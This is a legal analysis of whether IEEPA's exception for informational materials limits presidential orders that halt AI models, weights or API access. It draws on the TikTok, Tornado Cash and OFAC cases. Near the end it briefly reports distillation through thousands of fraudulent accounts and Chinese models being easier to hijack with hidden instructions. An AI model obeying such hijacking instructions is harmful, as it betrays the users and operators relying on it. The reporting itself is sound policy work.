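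Before Judge Nichols, the government did not dispute that TikTok's videos were "information or informational materials", or that users exchanged them across borders. The first point would have been hard to dispute, since the statute lists films, photographs and artworks. The government argued that it had regulated only commercial services and that any effect on the videos was incidental. Lawyers defending an AI halt order could make the same argument, but they could also deny that weights or AI answers are information at all.

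### Does "indirectly" refer to purpose or effect?

The government's defence depended on what the exception means by "indirectly". Beetlestone and Nichols both ruled against the government, but they interpreted the word differently.

Beetlestone considered the effect of the prohibitions enough for the exception to apply. Without hosting and the other services, TikTok would stop working in the United States, and Americans could no longer exchange videos with the app's 600 million or more users abroad. The government distinguished between regulating speech and burdening it incidentally, a distinction that came from the older rulings upholding embargoes on publications. In her view, Congress rejected that distinction when it put "indirectly" into the statute.

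She accepted that some effects are too remote to count. In *Walsh v. Brady* (1991), the federal appeals court in Washington had upheld limits on travel to Cuba challenged by a businessman who wanted to arrange imports of political posters. Those limits affected posters only tangentially, whereas the TikTok prohibitions would close a service that exists for communication. When government lawyers warned that her reading would create an "IEEPA-free zone", she answered that Congress had already created one by passing the exception.

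They also objected that the president would lose the power to freeze assets, which is central to most sanctions. Beetlestone replied that the exception limits asset freezes like any other measure, but that a freeze might burden information too tangentially for the exception to apply. Under that reasoning, the president might be able to freeze a foreign investor's stake in an AI company while the company keeps serving its users.

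Nichols agreed with the government that purpose matters, reasoning that a regulator cannot control something indirectly without having a goal in mind. In his view, the exception applies if one of the government's goals is to control information, even if the order works by restricting banks or hosting companies. It does not apply if the government is pursuing something else and the burden on information is incidental.

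The government lost under this test because of its own documents. Nichols looked for its goals in the president's order and the Commerce memorandum behind the prohibitions, and gave little weight to what its lawyers said later. Both documents described the aims as stopping propaganda and protecting data, and the memorandum included "text, images, video, and audio" in the data the government wanted to keep from China. At a November hearing, the government's lawyers claimed that the prohibitions did not indirectly regulate anything, not even data, but Nichols could not reconcile that claim with the documents.

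He illustrated the test with the *New York Times*. The government might be able to shut the newspaper down for smuggling drugs along with its papers, because the goal would be to stop the drugs. But the government could not shut it down to keep out Russian propaganda, even by forbidding ink suppliers to deal with it.

The choice between the tests could decide an AI company's case. Suppose the president cuts off foreign customers' API access and a court accepts that a model's answers are information. Under Beetlestone's test, the company would have a strong claim whatever the president's reasons, because the order would stop the answers from crossing the border. Under Nichols's test, it would have a strong claim if the order cited fears that foreigners would learn from the model how to make a weapon. If the order instead cited AI agents that break into computer networks, the government could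 argue that it wanted to stop the break-ins and that blocking the answers was a side effect.

Officials could not count on winning by omitting awkward reasons from the final order. The Commerce memorandum raised a concern about propaganda and, near its end, described data protection as the objective, but Nichols held that the propaganda concern still counted. One informational goal was enough for the exception to apply, which could matter for AI because policy documents often list many of its risks together.

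Beetlestone's test gives courts less guidance than Nichols's. Almost every measure against a communications company affects communications, and she said little about which effects count as tangential because she did not think the TikTok prohibitions were a close case. But Nichols's test rewards officials who plan ahead and describe their aims in neutral terms. A judge could avoid that result by treating a complete shutdown as strong evidence that officials intended to stop the information, whatever the order's stated purpose.

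### The government's other arguments in the TikTok cases

In *Marland* the government also relied on the "fully created" rule. It argued that the exception did not cover most TikTok videos because they do not exist until a user makes them with the app. Beetlestone had to follow *Amirnazmi*, but she declined to enter a "technical and metaphysical debate" about when a video exists. She pointed out that OFAC had written its rule for the Iran embargo, while a different department had issued the TikTok prohibitions. More importantly, she thought *Amirnazmi* was about custom-made goods, which have little effect on the general exchange of information. TikTok's videos reached a huge audience, so the exception protected them.

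That distinction would be difficult to apply to a chatbot. The service may have as many users as TikTok, which would favour protection, but each answer goes to the one person who asked for it, like a custom-made product. Beetlestone did not have to decide whether the size of the service or the nature of what it delivers matters more, because TikTok's videos went from one person to many.

Nichols was more critical of OFAC's rule. He objected that it let officials restrict any marketing or production service, even to control the information the service helped to spread. He accepted that many restrictions on marketing are lawful, but he thought the rule contradicted the word "indirectly" by treating all of them as lawful whatever their aim. His view does not bind other judges. But *Amirnazmi* does not bind judges in Washington or California, so an AI company based in San Francisco could sue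 in either place and argue that Nichols was right.

The government also cited a 2014 law that lets the president use IEEPA against foreigners who steal American trade secrets through computer networks. It argued that Congress must have expected the president to be able to act against internet companies. Both judges replied that measures under that law must still respect the exception. The same answer would apply to an order that the president justified by the theft or copying of American AI models. Preventing theft is a legitimate goal, but it does not authorise the government to block information.

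Nichols also relied on IEEPA's separate protection for personal communications that do not involve "a transfer of anything of value". The government argued that TikTok profits from every message its users send. Nichols answered that telephone companies also profit from calls, and the statute explicitly mentions telephone communications, so the transfer of value must be between the people communicating, not to the company that connects them. That reading would not protect a paid chatbot, because its provider supplies the answers itself and looks more like a participant than a carrier.

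Both judges rejected the claim that courts could not review the prohibitions. Beetlestone allowed that declaring an emergency may be a political question, but said that whether the resulting measures stay within the statute is a legal question that judges can answer. The plaintiffs challenged the Commerce Department's list of prohibitions because Commerce, unlike the president, is an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenges to federal agencies. Beetlestone added that she could have reviewed the list even without that law, because courts may stop officials who exceed an express statutory limit.

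Under the same law, Nichols also found that Commerce had failed to consider an obvious alternative, as agencies must. ByteDance was already negotiating to sell TikTok's American business, and Commerce had written in its memorandum that a complete sale would remove the danger. Yet the department set the ban to take effect even if the sale went through, and did not consider waiting for it. This fault did not depend on the exception, so Commerce would face the same objection if it halted an AI service without considering a narrower measure that its own staff had identified, such as blocking particular accounts.

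### How much weight the TikTok rulings carry

Both judges were deciding whether to block the prohibitions while the lawsuits continued, so they ruled only on the likely outcome. In the Third Circuit, a plaintiff at that stage needs a chance of winning that is "significantly better than negligible, but not necessarily more likely than not". Beetlestone expressed no doubt about her reading of the statute, but her ruling was never a final judgment.

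The government appealed, but no appeals court ruled on the merits. President Biden revoked the TikTok order in June 2021, and the Justice Department dropped the appeals that summer. Congress later acted against TikTok through a separate law, to which IEEPA's exception did not apply. The 2020 trial court rulings therefore remain persuasive authority, which other courts may follow or ignore. The two judges reached the same result. Neither relied on deference to an agency, so the end of *Chevron* does not weaken their rulings.

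The cases also show how quickly a company might get relief. TikTok was gaining 424,000 American users a day, and it argued that users who left during a ban would not come back. Nichols accepted that even a short shutdown would cause harm that a later judgment could not repair. An AI provider that was cut off could make a similar argument about customers who move to a competitor.

A customer's lawsuit might not win an order as broad as Beetlestone's. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025) the Supreme Court held that judges generally may not issue injunctions that go further than the plaintiffs need. Beetlestone had justified her order partly on the ground that nobody could keep TikTok working for three users and their millions of followers without keeping it working for everyone. An AI company's customers do not depend on each other like that. The company could restore service to one customer and leave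 the rest cut off, so a lawsuit by a single customer might help only that customer, and a lawsuit by the company would be more useful.

### Code for a cryptocurrency mixer

Roman Storm co-founded Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency "mixer". Users deposit cryptocurrency into a common pool and withdraw it to a new address, which hides the link between the deposit and the withdrawal. According to prosecutors, North Korean hackers under US sanctions used the service to launder hundreds of millions of dollars in stolen funds. In August 2023 the government charged Storm in New York with conspiring to launder money, operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business and violate IEEPA.

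Storm asked the court to dismiss the charges. He argued that he had published software, that the exception covers software as informational material, and that the First Amendment protects it as speech. In September 2024 Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused. At that stage a judge must assume the indictment's factual claims are true, and the indictment described a business that Storm and his partners ran for profit. Failla did not accept his claim that the government was prosecuting him merely for writing code. She also distinguished code that expresses ideas from the use of code to make a computer perform functions, and held that the First Amendment does not protect that use as speech.

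The sanctions charge has still not produced a verdict. On August 6, 2025, a jury convicted Storm of the money-transmitting conspiracy but could not agree on the other two counts, according to Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting* (2025). A deadlock sets no precedent, and it does not show whether any juror had doubts about the exception, since jurors may have disagreed only about what Storm knew or intended.

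Prosecutors decided to retry Storm on both unresolved counts and asked for a date in October 2026, according to the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group for the cryptocurrency industry. Storm had meanwhile asked Failla to acquit him, arguing that the evidence was too weak. At a hearing on that request, one prosecutor implied that people whose money mixed with criminal funds in Tornado Cash might also be liable, according to Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*. In August 2026 Failla moved the retrial to April 26, 2027 because she had not yet ruled on the request (The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026)).

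A 2024 Fifth Circuit decision against OFAC also involved Tornado Cash. The court held that the mixer's unchangeable programs were not "property" under IEEPA because nobody could own or control them. That ruling did not end Storm's prosecution, which concerns his alleged dealings with sanctioned hackers, not OFAC's listing of the software. The two cases make it important to distinguish publishing a program from operating a service, as a company does when it sells API access. A developer who posts open weights and does nothing more is in a better position than Storm, whom prosecutors accuse of running a website and profiting from its use.

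The case of Virgil Griffith, another cryptocurrency developer, shows that even a talk can count as a service. Griffith spoke at a conference in North Korea in 2019 after the State Department had refused him permission to travel there. Prosecutors charged him with conspiring to provide services to the country, and he replied that he had only shared publicly available information. A federal judge in New York declined to dismiss the charge in 2021. Griffith pleaded guilty later that year, so no jury decided whether his talk was information or a service. He received a 63-month sentence.

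### Why TikTok did better than the software sellers

Judges applied the exception to a platform that carries its users' expression, but not to tools or advice that performed a task for a sanctioned party. Scirica came close to stating this principle when he stressed that ChemPlan had "singular functional utility" for its Iranian buyers. An American model that writes software for a sanctioned company would be performing a task in much the same sense, while a model that answers a foreign student's history questions would look more like a publication.

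But the cases differed in more than the type of product. TikTok and its users sued before the ban took effect and had broken no law. Amirnazmi, Storm and Griffith were criminal defendants accused of knowingly helping Iran or North Korea. The TikTok prohibitions would also have silenced many Americans, whereas stopping ChemPlan's sale to Iran silenced no one in the United States. There are too few cases to tell how much of the difference in outcomes came from the products and how much from the parties.

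A lawsuit against an AI halt order would probably combine features of both groups. Like TikTok, the company would have millions of customers and would seek protection before anyone had accused it of a crime. Its product would be more like ChemPlan, because customers pay for the work it does as well as the information it provides. The government would therefore focus on the product and dispute that the material crossing the border is information, a point it conceded to TikTok.

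## Are model weights and AI answers informational materials?

No court has decided whether the informational-materials exception covers an AI model or anything it produces. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models, addresses the question only in a footnote, which calls one of the models and its outputs "arguably" informational materials. Model weights easily pass OFAC's "fully created" rule because the file is complete before anyone receives it, but they may not count as "information" because nobody can read them. AI answers are usually plain text and should count as information easily, but they may fail the "fully created" rule because the model writes them only after the customer asks.

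### Why weights might count

A language model answers a prompt by running the text through a long series of calculations. The weights are the numbers in those calculations, and they determine what the answer contains, according to NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy. During training, a program, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well, so the finished weights retain many of the facts and patterns in that text. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, splits an AI system into its components and describes weights as the part that encodes knowledge, as distinct from the source code, which defines the system's structure. The paper is about policy on open models, not IEEPA, but a lawyer for an AI company could cite it to argue that weights are informational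 materials.

That lawyer would rely mainly on the words Congress added in 1994, especially "any information". The list of examples is open, so the absence of AI models from it does not show that they are excluded.

The last sentence of the exception suggests that "information" includes some technical material. That sentence removes certain exports from the exception, including items under export controls that serve nonproliferation. Such controls rarely cover art or literature, and Congress would have had little reason to remove technical material if "information" had never included it. The Justice Department's 2025 definition is hard to reconcile with that sentence because it excludes "technical" as well as "functional" data. Government lawyers could reply that Congress was thinking of reactor manuals and missile drawings, which engineers read. That reply would defend the exclusion of functional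 data but concede that technical data can qualify as information.

Published weights also circulate much as other publications do. Thousands of people can download the same file, and the developer does not tailor it to any of them. In *Amirnazmi*, the Iranian software case, the court said that OFAC could not restrict standardised, widely circulated material. Weights on a public website seem to fit that description if they are information.

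### Why they might not

People read, watch or listen to every item on the statute's list, but not to model weights. LawAI called weights purely functional because they tell a computer what to do and humans cannot read or interpret them. LawAI was explaining why the First Amendment might protect weights less than other software, but the government could use the same reasoning to argue that weights are not "information" under the statute.

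An AI company can reply that the need for a machine cannot by itself disqualify a file, because Congress listed CD-ROMs, tapes and microfilm, which people also need machines to read.

The government could accept that and still distinguish weights. A CD-ROM drive shows the user what an author put on the disc. A film stored on a computer is also a long string of numbers, but decoding it produces the same film every time, and a director made that film. Running a set of weights produces a different answer to each prompt rather than a fixed work, and most of those answers are texts that no person had written or seen before, so in that respect a model is more like a chess program than a film.

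The company could then point out that publishers in 1994 sold games as well as encyclopaedias on CD-ROM, and that a game also shows each player something different. Congress listed the disc without restricting what it could hold. But Congress also wrote in the same clause that format does not matter, so a listed format can hardly protect everything stored on it. Tapes and discs are probably on the list because they carry recordings and texts.

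The claim that humans can learn nothing from weights is also exaggerated. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article on US policy towards Chinese models, acknowledges that users can inspect and adapt open models. Researchers also study weights as data to find out how a model works. But most people download weights to run them, and a judge who asked what weights are mainly for would probably side with the government.

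Judges would also worry about the consequences of ruling for the company. If weights count as information simply because they are data, so does every computer program, including one written to break into a bank's computers. IEEPA would then lose much of its force against software, except where the final sentence of the exception restored it. A court could avoid this by holding that the weights of a language model count, because they encode knowledge drawn from text and produce more text, while the weights that steer a drone do not. The most advanced models would be hard to classify because they both write essays and operate computers.

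The government's reasons for a halt order could undercut its argument that model weights contain no information. If officials want to stop a release because the model would teach people to make a pathogen, they are treating the weights as a store of dangerous knowledge. They would not have this difficulty if they were worried about a model that breaks into networks on its own, because they would be objecting to what the software does.

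The company has a slightly better argument on the text, mainly because of the word "any", and judges no longer have to defer to the agencies' narrower definitions. But software suppliers have so far failed to win protection under the exception, and a court could reasonably deny it to AI weights too.

### Answers written on request

A paragraph explaining the causes of the First World War is information whether a person or a model wrote it. The exception doesn't require a human author, and most chatbot output, such as text and pictures, is on the statute's list or close to it. Some outputs are less obviously informational, such as the commands an AI agent sends to another computer, which people may never read.

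The harder problem is timing, because much depends on which event counts as the transaction under OFAC's "fully created" rule. An AI answer doesn't exist when the customer subscribes or when they send the prompt. It exists only by the time it is delivered, and many services send each word as the model produces it. A company could argue that the delivery date is the one that counts, but then the rule would exclude nothing, because everything exists by the time it arrives. If OFAC's rule is valid and applies, it is fairly clear that ordinary AI answers fall outside the exception.

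The company might argue that the rule doesn't apply because the model is the existing work and a prompt only retrieves what is already in it. OFAC has accepted a similar argument for databases whose search functions only find and sort exempt material. The comparison works when a customer asks a model to find a passage in a published book, but not when the customer asks it to write a business plan, because the plan is not stored in the weights.

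Otherwise the company must persuade the court that the rule itself is invalid, at least for services that deliver information continuously. The company's best example is the news wire feeds on Congress's list, but a wire service sends the same story to many newspapers. AI answers are closer to the custom work that OFAC and the *Amirnazmi* court had in mind.

The government could also argue that the provider sells a service rather than information. When a foreign manufacturer emails questions to an American engineering consultant, the replies contain information, but OFAC would still call the work consulting. If the manufacturer put the same questions to an AI model, officials would see little reason to treat the answers differently. Providers' pricing gives this argument some support, since many charge by the amount of text processed, much as a utility charges for electricity.

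Calling the product a service does not settle whether the exception applies, because the exception also bars indirect regulation. In the TikTok cases, the government described app hosting as a service too, and lost. But those cases differ because TikTok's users made the videos and the hosting companies only carried them, while an AI provider's service creates the material. The service argument therefore adds little to the "fully created" rule, since both rest on the idea that work done to produce information is not yet information. A court that rejected the rule would probably be sceptical of the service argument as well.

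IEEPA's separate exception for personal communications gives a paying user little help, because the payment is a transfer of value, which the exception does not cover. The exception would still protect an unpaid letter that a user wrote with a model's help and sent to a relative, but it would not require the government to leave the model available.

### Cloud services for Russia

The government's best precedent for restricting AI services is a ban that OFAC issued on June 12, 2024, and that took effect three months later. OFAC's *Determination Pursuant to Section 1(a)(ii) of Executive Order 14071* forbids Americans to supply anyone located in Russia with IT consultancy and design services, or with technical support and cloud-based services for enterprise management software and for design and manufacturing software.

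OFAC (2024) said in published answers about the ban that it was meant to disrupt the Russian defence industry's reliance on Western IT systems. OFAC defined cloud-based services to include delivering software over the internet. A customer of such a service uses software on someone else's servers, as an API customer does.

The list of enterprise software includes "business intelligence" programs, which turn a company's records into reports and charts. A Russian manager who reads one of those reports is receiving information that the program produced on request, but OFAC bans the arrangement as a service. Officials could describe access to an AI model in the same way. For some uses they might not need a new category, because OFAC's definition of IT design services includes "writing the computer code necessary to create" an application. An American company whose AI agent wrote custom software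 for a Russian firm would come close to doing what OFAC has already banned.

OFAC still permits many software and internet services. An American company may not sell a Russian company a cloud subscription for enterprise resource planning, but it may sell one for electronic health records. It may also provide internet access, virtual private networks, and free, publicly available web applications for email, spreadsheets and documents. OFAC treats custom-made software as a design service, but not the retail sale of off-the-shelf software. A free public chatbot resembles the applications OFAC permits, while an assistant built into a company's business software resembles those it bans. OFAC did not explain whether it permitted free applications because the law required it to or because it did not want to ban them.

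That silence limits the value of the precedent. In the same set of answers, OFAC repeats that imports and exports of information are "generally exempt" from sanctions under IEEPA, and the determination itself applies "except to the extent provided by law". An American supplier could therefore invoke the exception against the Russian ban. OFAC evidently thinks that the cloud services on its list are not informational materials, but it gives no test for distinguishing them, and an agency's practice is not a court ruling. The ban's aim was also easier to defend than an AI order's might be, because OFAC wanted to deprive Russian manufacturers of working tools and any loss of information was incidental.

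An earlier ban on services to Russia shows how AI could upset the distinctions OFAC relies on. The ban covered accounting, management consulting and help with setting up companies and trusts. OFAC explained that Americans could still design and supply software for those tasks, so long as they did not provide the banned services themselves. An American could sell a Russian firm an accounting program but could not keep its books. An AI model that keeps the books is software that also does the accountant's work.

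The Harvard Law Review essay cites the cloud restrictions as a sign that IEEPA reaches further than export control rules in some respects. Even so, it calls IEEPA an "even shakier" basis for restricting access to Anthropic's models, and the first reason it gives is the informational-materials exception. The essay discusses the exception briefly and does not work out whether it covers weights or answers, so it is mainly evidence that lawyers see the problem.

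### An American lab posts open weights

If officials used IEEPA to stop an American lab from posting a finished model's weights on a public website, they would first have to show that IEEPA applies. That requires a foreign interest in the model, and there may be none if an American company developed and owns it. Officials could argue that foreigners will acquire an interest by downloading copies, but if a possible future download were enough, IEEPA would cover nearly everything on the internet. A foreign investor or co-developer would make a foreign interest easier to show.

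If the court accepts that IEEPA applies, the lab can invoke the exception, and most of its elements are simple:

- Posting a file for download worldwide exports it, at the latest when someone abroad fetches a copy.
- The lab charges nothing, which is irrelevant because the exception applies "whether commercial or otherwise".
- The file exists before the lab posts it, and the lab does not alter it for anyone, so OFAC's rule is satisfied.
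- Whether the file is "information" remains open.

The lab would probably publish other things with the weights, such as source code, a technical report and instructions for use. Nobel and colleagues argue that policymakers should consider each component of an AI system separately, and a court would have to do so here. The report and instructions are publications, so unless they contain export-controlled or secret material, IEEPA gives the president no power to stop their export, however the court classifies the weights.

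The lab's claim for the weights is the strongest that any AI company could bring under the exception, because only one element is in serious doubt. Predicting that the lab would win is still a guess. Officials have been cautious about restricting published weights under other laws too. The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted exports of the most powerful models' weights, but it exempted publicly available models, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

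### The lab sends private weights to a foreign partner

Suppose the lab keeps its weights secret but agrees to send a copy to a partner company in another country. The foreign interest is clear because the partner has a contract for the file, and the transfer is clearly an export.

Keeping weights secret does not necessarily defeat the claim that they are informational materials. Congress listed publications first, but it also listed photographs and artworks, and *Cernuda* protected paintings that existed in a single copy. The exception does not require the owner to offer the material to the public. Still, private weights lack the wide circulation that made the TikTok videos and the *Amirnazmi* court's magazine example easy to defend. The partner is also buying the file to run it in a business, which makes the weights look more like industrial equipment.

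The terms of the deal could decide whether OFAC's rule applies. If the lab finished the model before signing and sends the same version it uses, the file was "fully created". If the partner paid for part of the training, or signed during the training run, the file did not exist at the date of the deal. If the lab trains the model further on the partner's documents, OFAC could call that a substantive alteration. Engineers who help the partner install the model are providing a service, whatever the file's legal status. A careful lab would therefore sell a finished model unaltered and put any support in a separate contract that it could give up.

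Even then, the result is less certain for private weights than for open weights. The exception's final sentence lets certain export controls override it, and those controls usually don't cover published material, so private weights are at greater risk.

### A Canadian developer pays for API access

The third case is the most common. A software developer in Toronto pays an American company for API access and builds the model into an app. The president forbids the company from serving foreign customers.

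IEEPA can reach people in countries that aren't hostile, but the order must deal with the threat that the president declared. Officials might justify covering Canadians by pointing to the use of proxies. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* recounts Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese labs used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The labs were collecting answers to train their own models, a practice known as distillation. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time. A Canadian address therefore proves little about who is reading the answers. A narrower order could follow OFAC's Russian ban, which covers sales to a company in a third country only when someone in Russia ultimately receives the benefit.

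An order justified as a way to stop distillation would risk triggering the exception, because its purpose would be to keep the text of the answers from Chinese labs. Under the test that Judge Nichols applied to TikTok, the exception can cover an order that aims to control information. The answers would still have to qualify as information that already exists.

The developer's contract gives a foreign national an interest in the service, and the answers travel to Canada. In June 2026 the Commerce Department treated access to a model as an export, a position that the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called novel. The government would therefore find it hard to deny that something is exported here. It could still do so under IEEPA, which is separate from export control law, but it would more likely argue that the export is a service.

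Whether a model's answers count as informational materials would depend partly on the app. An explanation of a tax bill, shown to the person who wanted it, looks like a publication for one reader. But if the app uses the model to sort incoming messages by urgency, each answer may be just a label that another program reads.

OFAC's rule is the developer's main obstacle. In the Third Circuit, where *Amirnazmi* binds trial judges, the developer would probably lose if officials had written the rule into the order. A judge in Washington or California could reject the rule, but would have to explain why custom work on demand is not a service. The government seems more likely to win in those courts too.

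The developer could also argue that prompts are informational materials. A person in Toronto who sends a page of text to a server in California is importing information into the United States, and an order that makes the company refuse foreign prompts would stop that import. This argument avoids the "fully created" rule because the page existed before it was sent. The government would answer that nobody in California reads the page, and that a customer's instructions are part of the service they request. A judge may well agree with the government.

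### Downloading Chinese open weights

The exception protects imports as well as exports, and an American who downloads a Chinese model is importing it. The arguments over whether the model's weights are informational materials are the same as for American weights, but the downloader has an advantage because the exception's final sentence removes protection only from certain exports. If weights are informational materials, IEEPA gives the president no power to stop Americans from importing them, even if export controls cover them.

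The foreign interest is easy to find when the Chinese developer keeps rights in the model. Just Security reports that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, requires any company with more than $20 million in annual revenue that offers models as a service to make a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. Payments under such an agreement would not remove protection, just as a promoter's payments for Iranian films did not in *Kalantari*.

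The foreign interest in a model may fade as the model spreads. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asks how a ban would treat an American company that runs a Chinese model on local servers, or a version that an American startup has improved. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a report with the House select committee on China, notes that users can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on in other products. After enough of these changes and transfers, officials might struggle to show that any foreigner still has an interest in what an American company is running. If they succeeded, the company could cite *Cernuda*, in which the exception protected Cuban paintings bought inside the United States.

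The Trump administration has considered restrictions on Chinese AI models since 2025. It has weighed placing Chinese labs on a sanctions list, issuing security warnings and making American hosts of Chinese models legally liable, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. The Commerce Department drafted supply-chain rules as early as summer 2025. A source told Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) that the approaches were not outright bans but would have a chilling effect on American companies that rely on the models.

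Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also threatened to sanction Chinese firms that engage in large-scale distillation and to add them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations that need a licence to receive American exports. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that listing a lab would effectively cut off American access to its models without a licence. That seems doubtful, because the list restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, has been on the list since January 2025, and the American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have built its models into their products. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had not listed any Chinese open-weight lab over distillation by mid-October 2026.

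Just Security's distillation article proposes a new emergency under IEEPA, with full blocking sanctions on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax if milder measures fail. Those sanctions would forbid Americans to deal in the companies' property, but they would not remove IEEPA's exception for informational materials, which OFAC's own guidance recognises. If weights qualify, an American could keep downloading a blocked lab's finished models but could not legally pay the lab to customise one.

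*Test, Standardize, Restrict* opposes a hasty general ban but suggests that the Commerce Department could use its programme for securing information and communications technology to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending prompts to Chinese APIs. The article does not mention the informational-materials exception, although the president created the programme by delegating IEEPA powers to the commerce secretary (Federal Register, 2024). A president cannot delegate a power that Congress withheld, so the exception clearly limits the programme, though its effect on weights is uncertain.

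The two halves of the proposal would fare differently in court. A Chinese API creates its answers on request, so the government could defend a ban on using one with the "fully created" rule. It could not use that rule against hosting a finished set of weights, so it would have to argue that weights are functional. It could cite the programme's June 2024 ban on Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. Commerce acted against Kaspersky because Russian law required the company to cooperate with the intelligence services and its product had privileged access to users' computers. The comparison is imperfect because, as the article concedes, a Chinese model on an American server need not send any data to China.

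Some of the article's reasons for restrictions would help the government, and others would hurt it. The helpful ones are complaints about defective software. Government testers found Chinese models more vulnerable to hidden instructions that hijack them, and the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt touched on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. But the article also objects that the models deny the Tiananmen Square massacre and present Beijing's territorial claims as fact. If officials gave that as a reason for a ban, they would be trying to keep out foreign propaganda, which Judge Nichols said IEEPA did not let them do to TikTok.

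The exception could also cover milder measures, because Congress barred the president from regulating information as well as prohibiting it. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, favours mandatory safety testing for every model, Chinese or not. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Treasury and White House officials were discussing a requirement that companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. The requirement would cover companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service. The officials hoped that publicity would discourage companies from using the models. If weights are information and the president imposed either testing or disclosure under IEEPA, a company could argue that this indirectly regulated an import. Congress could impose both duties by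 ordinary law, to which the exception would not apply.

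## Can export control law reach what the exception protects?

The last sentence of the informational-materials exception excludes exports "otherwise controlled" under two named provisions of export control law, and exports that would break the espionage laws. Officials might therefore place an AI model under export control and then use IEEPA to block its export, even if a court accepted that the model is information. But Congress repealed both provisions in 2018 and did not update the exception.

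The espionage laws are still in force, but they would rarely help the government halt a model. They punish people who gather or pass on national defence information. A model trained on classified documents might contain such information, but a commercial model already available to the public almost certainly would not.

### A reference to a repealed law

In 1988 Congress excluded from the exception any exports controlled for national security under section 5 of the Export Administration Act of 1979. In 1994 it also excluded exports controlled for foreign policy reasons under section 6, but only where those controls promote nonproliferation or antiterrorism.

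The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) repealed almost all of the 1979 act, including those two sections. The exception, in the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*, still cites them by their later code numbers, 4604 and 4605, and the editors have added a note there recording the repeal.

ECRA's transition rules don't fill the gap. The U.S. Code's *Transition provisions* keep regulations, orders and licences that were in effect on August 13, 2018 in force until officials change them. Congress also made other laws' references to countries found to support terrorism under section 6(j) of the old act point to ECRA, but it made no similar change for IEEPA's exception.

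A challenger would argue that the reference to the repealed section therefore no longer has any effect. Officials cannot impose new controls under that section, so a control first imposed in 2025 or 2026 could not take an AI model out of the exception. Congress knew that other laws cited the 1979 act, since it updated one group of those citations, but it did not update this one.

Government lawyers would ask the court to substitute ECRA for the act it replaced. That would require judges to make an amendment Congress did not make. The substitution would also be awkward to apply, because the exception treats national security and foreign policy controls differently, while ECRA combines both purposes in one set of powers.

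The usual rule for cross-references leads to a result between these two. When Congress cites a particular section of another law, courts normally assume that it adopted the section as it stood at the time, so a later repeal makes no difference. The exception would then still exclude whatever sections 5 and 6 allowed the government to control in 1994. OFAC's Cuban definition fits this approach. As quoted by TURBOFAC, a research service on sanctions law, it excludes items that "would be controlled for export" under the 1979 act and cites the 1993 text. TURBOFAC says only that ECRA may indirectly affect the exception's scope.

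The government has another argument that the old limits still apply. Under the U.S. Code's *Effect on other acts*, nothing in ECRA should be read to modify or repeal other laws that authorise export controls, unless ECRA provides otherwise. IEEPA is one of those laws. If the repeal had implicitly enlarged the exception, it would have reduced the president's power over exports under IEEPA.

### ECRA has the same limit

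Export control law might seem to let officials avoid the exception, because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues its export controls, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under ECRA and not IEEPA. The Harvard Law Review essay on the June order against Anthropic therefore describes the exception as a limit that the EAR lacks.

The essay overlooks a clause in ECRA. Under section 4813(b) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, officials may not use ECRA to control the export, reexport or in-country transfer of an item that IEEPA's exceptions put beyond the president's power. An in-country transfer moves an item to a new user or use within one foreign country. The clause allows for the president's power to override the exception for donated food and medicine, but contains no override for information. The EAR doesn't repeat this limit, but as a regulation it can't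 go further than the statute that authorises it.

Section 4813(b) makes IEEPA's outdated reference to the 1979 act much more important. If a court read the exception as referring to ECRA, the act's successor, the test would be circular. A model would lose the exception's protection once Commerce controlled it, but Commerce could control it only if the exception didn't protect it. Officials could then strip protection from almost anything by listing it on national security grounds. The word "otherwise" in the exception counts against that result, because it suggests that the control must rest on something other than the order in dispute.

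If a court instead treats the reference as having no effect, Commerce loses far more than its power over AI. ECRA defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. If the exception protected all such information, Commerce could not stop a company from sending China the instructions for making advanced chips. Congress is unlikely to have authorized controls on technology and forbidden them in the same law.

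Judges would probably avoid both results by reading the exception as if the 1979 sections were still there. The old act let the government control technical data with military uses, so Commerce could keep controlling chip designs, while section 4813(b) would still protect books, films and news. On that reading, officials could probably control the weights of a model with serious military uses. A challenger could still argue that Commerce had no authority to impose a particular licence requirement. If that were so, the model was never properly "controlled", and the exception would still apply.

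### Published software and the 2025 rule on weights

Section 734.7 of the EAR separately excludes published material. Technology and software fall outside the regulations once the public can obtain them without restrictions on sharing them further, for example from an open website. BIS still controls some published encryption software, a control left over from the 1990s disputes over whether code is speech.

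Unlike IEEPA's exception, this exclusion requires a developer to prove only that the weights are public, not that they are "information". Open weights are therefore no longer subject to the EAR once the developer posts them. But BIS wrote the exclusion and could narrow it itself, while narrowing IEEPA's exception would take an act of Congress.

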